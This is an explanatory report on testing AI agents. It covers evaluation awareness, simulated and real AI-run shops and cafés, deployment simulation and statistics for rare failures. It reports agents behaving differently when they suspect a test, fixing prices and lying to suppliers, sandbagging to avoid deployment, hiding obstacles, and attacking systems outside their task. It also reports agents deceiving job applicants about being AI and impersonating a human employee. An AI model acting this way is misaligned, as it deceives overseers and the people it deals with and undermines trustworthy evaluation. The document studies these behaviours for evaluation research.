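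GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed still more signs of awareness, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Because awareness also rose, an employer can't tell how much of that improvement would appear in a real workplace.

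### Better behaviour and worse behaviour

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. The two other open models also tended to act unsafely less often when they suspected a test. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

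Anthropic tested the effect more directly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers found internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, which were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement. Suppressing the features might also have made the model less wary of genuine fraud, which could account for some of the increase in misconduct.

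Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. That explanation is fairly innocent, but a company's agent could still behave worse at work than in the test if nothing at work reminds it of those principles.

Awareness of the simulation can also make behaviour worse. Andon Labs quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Before one price agreement, Claude Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed agents to message competitors and that nothing in the rules seemed to forbid coordination. It accepted the agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

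In another case Opus 4.8 declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs interprets this as fear of a penalty programmed into the simulation, and contrasts it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused on grounds of ethics and integrity. The quote contains no reference to a programmed penalty, so Opus 4.8 may have declined simply to follow the rules. But if Andon Labs is right, the model would refuse to collude only as long as it expected to be punished for it.

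A model can also recognise a test and misjudge what the test is for. In one *SayDo* episode, DeepSeek considered that refusing a dangerous instruction might be the correct response, but decided that the evaluator probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it. To correct an agent's score, an evaluator would therefore need to know both how often the agent suspects a test and what it thinks would earn a good score.

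### Does misconduct in a known simulation count?

One view is that a model that lies to an imaginary supplier has harmed nobody, so its lies predict little about how it would treat a real one. TechRepublic made the milder point that Claude Opus 5's vending results don't prove it would behave the same way in a live business. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, raised the same problem about GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model attacked outside software projects that weren't part of its task, and it often considered that its surroundings might be fake. AISI notes that if the model attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about real systems.

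In *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder replied that models differ from people playing a video game because they may not reliably distinguish the simulation from reality. AISI provides some support for this, citing earlier security incidents in which models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

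Bad behaviour in a recognised simulation matters more if the agent often mistakes real work for a test. Suppose an agent behaves badly in 30% of the runs it believes are simulated and 1% of those it believes are real. In a simulation it always recognises, its rate of bad behaviour will be 30%. If it mistakes one real job in 20 for a simulation, its rate at work is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45%. The simulated rate is about 12 times the rate at work, but the rate at work is still more than double what it would be if the agent never mistook a real job for a test.

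Estimates of this error differ enormously. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, close to the one in 20 in the example. But its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 0.018% of real conversations, and at that rate the mistakes would add almost nothing to the 1%. Many of the conversations it mislabelled involved users who were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Nobody has a comparable figure for an agent that has spent weeks in a company's systems, so Andon Labs has identified a real risk in its reply but hasn't shown that it is large.

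Andon Labs also argues that awareness alone can't explain which misdeeds a model avoids. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it. If the model thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, it should have been willing to do all three. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the first view. Andon Labs acknowledges that its other suggestion, that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, is more speculative. Developers might have trained the model more thoroughly against fraud than price-fixing. Evaluators could test the suggestion by keeping the misdeed the same and changing only how likely the agent thinks an audit is.

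The AISI exercises also show that a model can still follow rules when it recognises a simulation. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A model could also follow stated rules while treating the exercise as a game, so we can't infer from this result whether it took the exercise seriously. But the result suggests that a firm should state its limits explicitly, whichever side of the dispute is right.

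Misconduct also occurs in tests that look much more like real work. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol redo coding tasks from its own employees, about one task in 400 included an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's tendency to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. Opus 4.8, a different company's model, reasoned in much the same way about its cartel, which is weak evidence against the idea that such reasoning occurs only in games.

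### Mistakes and choices

Recognising a simulation should affect an agent's errors of competence less than its choices about conduct. An agent that misreads a delivery date doesn't choose to make the mistake, and knowing that it is in a simulation won't help it read the date correctly. In Vending-Bench, the agent also has a strong reason to avoid such errors, because its goal is to make money.

Opus 4.8's results show that these errors can have ordinary causes that don't depend on whether the model believed its customers were real. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort. At the highest setting, it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it had to condense its history more than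 twice as often and probably forgot more.

Some indirect experimental evidence supports the distinction. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked o3 during training on difficult tasks. The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share on capability tests stayed at zero. However, broader reasoning about grading increased on both. None of these studies changed an agent's awareness and measured mistakes and misconduct separately, so the main claim remains plausible but untested.

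Competence scores can also be unreliable. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, and the released version deliberately underperformed, or otherwise misbehaved, in 10.8% of samples. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also raises the possibility that a model might be careless because it thinks it is in a toy environment. Evaluators can therefore trust competence results more when the agent has a clear reason to do well, as it does in a business simulation.

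Some failures are hard to classify as mistakes or choices. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often failed to mention obstacles in two of OpenAI's tests. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* gives the example of a missing file that the model was supposed to edit. The agent may have made a mistake and not noticed that the file was missing, but if it noticed and chose not to report the problem, awareness of being in a simulation could affect that choice.

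A direct experiment would run two versions of the same simulated business, one in which the agent is told that everything is simulated and one with as few clues to this as possible. If the distinction is right, the rate of false statements to suppliers should differ between the versions much more than the rate of misread delivery dates.

### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

The main way to make agents less likely to recognise a test is to build it from records of real use. Williams and colleagues developed such a method at OpenAI, called deployment simulation. They take a random sample of past conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for known kinds of misconduct, and the share containing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released,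 the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that identified users. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the rebuilt conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of the rebuilt conversations. These results are expected because everything the model reads before its reply comes from a real user's conversation.

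OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misconduct rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misconduct would remain as common as it was with the previous model. But it beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

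The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked.

Outsiders have less suitable data. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Another option is to write artificial tests that look more like real use. Ivanov reports making such tests for scheming, called LURE, that were indistinguishable from production data.

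### When the agent's actions change the environment

An agent's next action may depend on hundreds of files, databases and network services, and may change them, whereas a chatbot's next reply depends only on the conversation so far. Evaluators can rarely restore an agent's whole environment to its earlier state. They also can't let an unreleased model act on the live systems, because it could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

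OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, this simulator could consult the original agent's work, a copy of the code from that date and a database of past tool responses, and had read-only access to some network services. A judge then tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

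The method was less convincing with a newer model. OpenAI repeated it on 54,218 employee tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% across several models in the original work. Astra and Sol faced the same tasks, so much of the increase probably comes from Astra itself.

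OpenAI checked whether awareness of the simulation could explain why Astra behaved better than Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though the check can't rule out awareness that didn't appear there.

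The method has a more basic limit for testing an agent that will work in an organisation for weeks. The new model takes over a history that an older model produced, and the test ends after the new model's first turn. That turn can include many tool calls, but it leaves little time for the new model's mistakes to compound. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but they were forecasting how often single replies contain misconduct, not how errors build up.

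Side effects are also difficult to reproduce. The original records are less useful when the new agent acts very differently from the old one, yet unexpected behaviour is what a safety test needs to catch. If the new agent closes a ticket that the old agent left open, the simulator has to predict the consequences. Without the firm's actual rules, it may return a plausible confirmation but fail to retire a laptop that the real system would have retired. A firm could avoid relying on such predictions by feeding archived requests and messages into a working copy of its software, although the agent might still notice that nobody outside the copy ever replies.

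## Few runs, narrow scenarios and rare failures

Suppose an agent completes five runs of a realistic simulation without a serious failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes five runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 45%, because an agent that fails in 45% of its runs has about a one in 20 chance of five clean runs. Epoch AI notes that each Vending-Bench 2 score is an average of five runs. Tighter bounds require more runs, which quickly become expensive. A run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, and a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra cost Andon Labs $810.

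| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Output tokens | Fees at GPT-6 Astra's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.3–0.5 billion | $4,050 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.6–1 billion | $8,100 |
| 100 | 3% | 6–10 billion | $81,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 180–300 billion | $2.4 million |

A single failure in a small sample is just as hard to interpret. If one run in five fails, the 95% interval for the true rate is 0.5% to 72%. These bounds hold only if the grader notices every failure. If it misses half of them, 3,000 runs with no detected failures rule out only rates above one in 500.

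Running each task once can mislead too. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents often passed a task on some runs and failed it on others. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p here is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five.

A failure that occurs in one run per thousand might never affect a small firm, but it would occur about 100 times in 100,000 runs. Replaying single messages takes much less compute than simulating a year, so OpenAI's deployment simulation can use far larger samples, but OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

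### When many firms adopt the same model

US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by counting errors would take about three billion flight hours without one. Engineers instead rely partly on backups that fail independently. If two such systems each fail once in 1,000 flights, both fail on the same flight about once in a million. Two agents built on the same model lack this independence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that their agreement can make a wrong answer look reliable.

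Weaknesses shared between firms also matter. Suppose 100 firms use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, about one firm fails each month, and ten almost never fail in the same month. If every failure has the same cause, such as a new invoice format from a large supplier, all 100 firms fail at once about every eight years on average. The average failure rate is the same, but one failure a month is much easier to repair than 100 at once, and firms that trade with each other may pass on their errors.

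Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe the effect mathematically. They studied trading agents, and separated the part of each agent's action that responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value from everything else. If that remainder has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of its average over N agents is

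(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second doesn't. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the second term was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of similar models would therefore remove only about half the variance.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. This trend is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs in the analysis came from only seven models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) did find stronger correlations within companies and among larger models.

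Ross and colleagues also simulated a market. With accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The experiment shows how much damage a shared mistake can do, but because the researchers supplied the mistake, it can't be used to estimate how often one will arise.

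### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

An ordinary run uses most of its tokens on uneventful days. A tester can save many of them by starting the run at the moment when a failure becomes likely. Suppose an agent sends a payment and receives no reply in one run out of 500, and pays again in half of those cases. Ordinary testing would find one double payment per 1,000 runs on average, while starting every run just after the reply fails to arrive would find one in every two.

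The tester multiplies the two rates to get the overall frequency, 1/500 × 1/2 = 1/1,000. After 100 clean runs from this dangerous state, the same step gives an upper bound of about 3% × 1/500, or six in 100,000, which would otherwise take about 50,000 clean runs. However, this bound covers only double payments that follow a lost reply, and the tester must get the rate of lost replies from the firm's own logs.

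Fault injection creates the dangerous state during a run. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a live system to Netflix, whose engineers wanted to check that the rest would keep working. With agents, the tester might delay a tool's reply or replace it with an error. The resulting failure rate depends on how many faults the tester injects, so it is a poor estimate of how often the agent would fail in real use until the tester adjusts it for how often each fault occurs there.

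Rabanser and colleagues injected connection, login and tool faults with a probability of 20%, and compared each model's success rate with its rate without them. Most models did almost as well with the faults. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt many models' performance more.

The kind of fault probably explains some of this resilience. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups, mostly with small or older models, on 12 types of fault. The set-ups passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to work properly but only about 48% of those in which it returned poor data. An agent can recognise a failure from an error message, but an outdated price looks like any other price. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) points out that existing tool-use benchmarks generally assume that tools respond correctly and on time, so they test neither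 kind of fault.

Fault injection can also test the scaffold, the software around the model. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted agents' actions at chosen moments, for example by crashing the program after a support ticket had changed but before confirmation arrived. Simple scaffolds repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases involving a crash or a repeated request. A scaffold with more safeguards never did. It kept a lasting record of each action, gave each action a fixed identifier so that the receiving system could reject duplicates, and checked that system after a crash. When Xu removed only the check after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed change, the scaffold couldn't determine whether the change had happened.

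The full set of safeguards reduced speed to about a seventh of the simplest scaffold's. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how often interruptions occur, which the experiment didn't measure. If one action in 10,000 were interrupted in this way, the simple scaffolds would duplicate about one action in 17,000.

Branching from saved states is useful when a failure develops in stages. Suppose an agent misreads a contract in one run out of ten, copies the mistake into the accounts in a tenth of those cases, and then pays the wrong supplier in a tenth of those. The tester makes 100 runs and saves the roughly ten in which the agent misreads the contract. The tester then starts 100 continuations from these saved states, saves the roughly ten in which the mistake reaches the accounts, and starts 100 more from those. About ten of the last group end in a wrong payment. These 300 partial runs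 give an estimated frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. In the ideal case, this estimate is about as precise as one from 3,000 complete runs.

Unlike the first two methods, branching doesn't require an outside estimate of how often the dangerous state occurs, because the tester measures each stage. The resulting estimate still describes only the simulated firm, and it can be unstable if most of the continuations come from one or two unusual runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts this branching method, called multilevel splitting, to language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to choose which unfinished outputs to continue, and weights each continuation so that this selection doesn't bias the final estimate.

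A saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested this with a coding task whose progress was stored in a database outside the code repository. Agents solved the task in four of five attempts with the whole sandbox restored, but in none of five with only the code restored. For a simulated company, the saved state would also have to include unread messages, scheduled jobs and the memories of simulated staff.

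Searching for bad scenarios quickly finds new kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how often they occur. A search that finds a failure on its thousandth attempt doesn't show that the failure occurs in one run out of 1,000. Selected cases can also be a poor way to predict whether a new model will be better or worse. For kinds of misconduct whose frequency changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time from a representative sample of conversations. Prompts that OpenAI had collected because they once caused failures gave the right direction only 54% of the time.

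Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the imbalance. For example, if 1% of a firm's jobs involve deleting records but half of the test jobs do, each failure in a deletion job should count as one fiftieth of a failure (0.01/0.5). The correction can't help with situations missing from the sample.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply the same idea to the model by altering its weights to make a chosen event more common. They then multiply each occurrence by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. On average, this was more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for one family of events rarer than one in ten million. But they tested only two small models, and the 95th-percentile error for events this rare on GPT-2 averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor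 of about 16. The ratios also multiply with every token, so the estimate becomes less stable as the output gets longer, and a simulated year of tens of millions of tokens would be far harder.

Finding a rare failure is only useful if developers can study it. *Chronicle* (2026) notes that running an agent again rarely reproduces the same failure, because the model's answers vary and the data it reads may have changed. Its method records every step, and reproduced each of six failed runs identically in all 20 repetitions. Developers can then run a corrected part of the software against the recorded steps to check whether it would have prevented the failure.

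### Situations that nobody built

A large number of runs can hide how few situations were tested. Xu's study had 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but all of them reused 96 recorded model responses to 24 invented cases. That is enough to compare safeguards, though it provides much less evidence about the variety of actions an agent might take at work.

Suppose 5% of the situations in an office always make an agent fail, and the other 95% never do. An evaluator who chooses one situation at random and runs it 100 times has a 5% chance of seeing a failure. Running 100 randomly chosen situations once each raises that chance to 99.4%. Repeated runs are still necessary when the agent's behaviour varies, but an evaluator with a limited budget should usually add situations before many more repetitions.

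Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to occupations and work activities in O*NET, the database that TheAgentCompany's designers also used. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

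Most of the benchmark tasks involve computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital, but it accounts for only 1.4% of the tasks. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. The benchmarks also concentrate on finding information and using computers and largely neglect dealing with other people, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in interaction failures.

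TheAgentCompany covers 30.4% of the work domains in this comparison and 56.1% of the skills. The domains include physical jobs, so an office simulation shouldn't be expected to cover them all. A single task can be enough to count a domain as covered, which inflates the percentages. Xu and colleagues warn against treating their tasks as a complete picture of any job.

This imbalance can badly distort an average. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of programming tasks and 10% of legal tasks. Its failure rate would be about 1.1% on a benchmark with 99% programming tasks and 1% legal tasks, but 8.2% in a law office where 80% of its work is legal and the rest is programming. The office could recalculate the average for its own mix of work, but only if the benchmark included enough legal tasks to measure the 10% failure rate.

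A task from the right occupation may still leave out what makes the work difficult. Simulated firms usually lack old systems, such as a payroll program that silently rejects names longer than 20 letters. Their records rarely contradict each other, so an agent doesn't have to decide which of two customer addresses is current. They have few of the unwritten rules that staff know, such as never invoicing a certain client before its board has met. They also mostly lack office politics, such as two managers who each claim the right to approve a purchase, or a department that withholds figures that make it look bad.

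Legal duties may be the most dangerous thing for a simulation to leave out. An agent that tidies a simulated shared drive might get full marks for deleting old drafts. In a real firm, a court case might require the firm to keep those drafts, and the notice could be in a lawyer's inbox that the agent can't read. Running the simulation 3,000 times wouldn't reveal this problem if nobody had included the court case.

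How much of this detail a test keeps depends partly on where its tasks come from. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, finds that experts write the most precise tasks, while tasks built from professional workspaces come closest to what people delegate. Workspace tasks usually cost more to build and check. Tasks can also come from the history of a business that an agent has already run. In a 2026 talk, Petersson described how records from Andon Labs' real cafes and shops can become repeatable tests. These records include complications that a designer might not think of, but only ones that have already happened in those businesses.

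### Connecting a testbed to live systems

A more direct way to add realism is to connect the agent to real websites, suppliers or company software. The agent then encounters real delays, changing prices and unscripted replies from people. But a purchasing agent might order real goods that nobody wants, or send one supplier's confidential prices to another.

Live connections also make it harder to collect enough runs. If an agent writes to 20 suppliers in each run, 3,000 runs would send at least 60,000 messages to people who may not know they are part of a test. The suppliers would soon change their behaviour or stop replying, so later runs would no longer be independent of earlier ones. The evaluator couldn't undo those changes as easily as they could reset a simulated database.

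A partial connection avoids some of these problems. For example, the agent could read real catalogues while a simulator receives its orders. This would test whether the agent can cope with real product descriptions and prices, but not what happens when a supplier delivers the wrong goods. Even read access needs restrictions, because the agent's web requests can reveal confidential information to the sites it visits. The evaluator could also allow real orders below a small spending limit, or have a person approve each one. Approval makes the test safer, but the reviewer may block a mistake whose consequences the evaluator wanted to observe.

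Containment can fail even when the developer intends to provide no connection. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that training later resumed without internet access. An evaluator who deliberately opens a connection therefore shouldn't rely on instructions to keep the agent within bounds. Separate test accounts, spending limits enforced by the bank and a network restricted to approved addresses would limit the damage if the agent ignored its instructions. Each restriction also removes some of the situations the live connection was meant to add.

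## Simulated runs compared with real operation

Andon Labs has let agents run both real and simulated shops, so its work offers the closest available comparison between a simulated business and a real one of the same kind. By the end of March 2025, a few weeks after Vending-Bench appeared, an agent was running a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Other agents have since run vending machines in several offices, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

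### The first shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop consisting of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

The shop was only partly real. The agent's emails never left the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. But the customers were real people who could argue with the agent. In Vending-Bench, customers could not ask for a discount, because a formula decided how much they bought at a given price.

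The shop lost money. Employees persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When ordering metal cubes became an office joke, the agent quoted prices without checking its costs and sold many at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

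Correcting the agent didn't help for long. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day and wrote in its notes that security had met with it and explained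 the whole thing as a joke. The agent went back to work, although this meeting had never taken place.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused the failure in the real business. It resembles the Vending-Bench run in which the agent misread a delivery date and eventually sent a report to the FBI, since both agents defended a false belief by inventing more facts. The real business was back to normal within about a day, but the simulated one never recovered.

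By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) says none had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from Andon Labs staff. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to use a nonexistent program to fill shopping carts on Amazon. When questioned, it gave the program's name and inputs.

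One failure came from the scaffold, whose Slack integration showed the agent only a person's name. Customers exploited this by copying the profile of an Andon Labs employee, and they persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to approve purchases.

### New models, sales software and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent received software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a tool for setting reminders. Its stock list now showed what each item had cost. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The business opened machines in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

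Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the discounts. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so customers often got their money back that way instead. On some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

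The agents still got into trouble with unusual requests. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. The tools and instructions changed at the same time, and Anthropic adds that its staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

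### The machine at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs installed an AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. The Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, behaved sensibly while only a few people could write to it, refusing to order a PlayStation or cigarettes.

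Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. Another got it to stop charging altogether by citing an invented company rule. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. In this version a person had to approve each purchase, so the newsroom was partly responsible for buying the PlayStation.

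The second version used Sonnet 4.5, had an agent called Seymour Cash as its manager and could place orders of up to $80 on its own. It held out for a while, until a reporter produced forged board documents suspending the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told its manager that this looked like fraud, and the manager demanded confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, the manager accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

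Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a full context window had made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals. Backlund and Petersson had found little sign of this effect in Vending-Bench, but their simulated runs did not include dozens of people adding arguments to the agent's history.

The newsroom trial is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between these shops. At about the same time, the same model with the same kind of manager was making money in Anthropic's own offices. The main difference was the customers, although the newsroom trial was also much shorter.

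### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent called Luna, opened in April 2026. According to the news site Observer, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors, held telephone interviews and hired two people. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, explaining that doing so might put off good candidates.

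SFist's *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI* (2026) reports that Luna scheduled nobody to work on opening day. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the shop closed for three days because it lacked staff. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* quotes a New York Times reporter who found two board games, four copies of a book about mushrooms and "so many candles". KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions large, unnecessary orders.

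A slower failure became known in August. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. When one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

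This failure compounded, since each late shift passed without the consequence the policy required. Most of the YC-Bench agents that lost money to bad clients had never written a note about them. Luna had the note but didn't look for it, so better note-taking would not have helped.

The shop lost $13,000 in its first month, according to NDTV. Luna later estimated its monthly costs at about $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. If those costs include the rent, the other costs were about $6,800, roughly the same as the estimated revenue. Andon Labs had chosen the lease, so the loss is a poor measure of Luna's mistakes. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

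### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona handled permits, utilities and job advertisements well. But it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To solve a problem with spoiled tomatoes, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf for customers to see.

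PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* adds that Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes none, which left the café without sandwiches. Mona also messaged the baristas outside working hours. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it pretended to be an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give priority to a human.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said that Gemini had lost 6,000 (currency not stated) in a few months and that GPT-5.5 had replaced it. Gemini had once agreed to a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate and seemed to be doing better, but it took over after the rush of visitors and pranks that followed the opening, so the two models' results aren't comparable.

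GPT-5.5 made a subtler mistake when asked to justify the café's opening hours. It concluded from past sales that the hours were ideal because nobody bought anything outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

### Which failures appeared where

The table compares these shops with Vending-Bench and its successors.

| Where seen | Failure | Simulated business | Real shops |
|---|---|---|---|
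| Simulation first | Treating a small problem as an emergency | A misread delivery date led to a report to the FBI | A manager agent declared a "nuclear" crisis when staff were slow to pay refunds |
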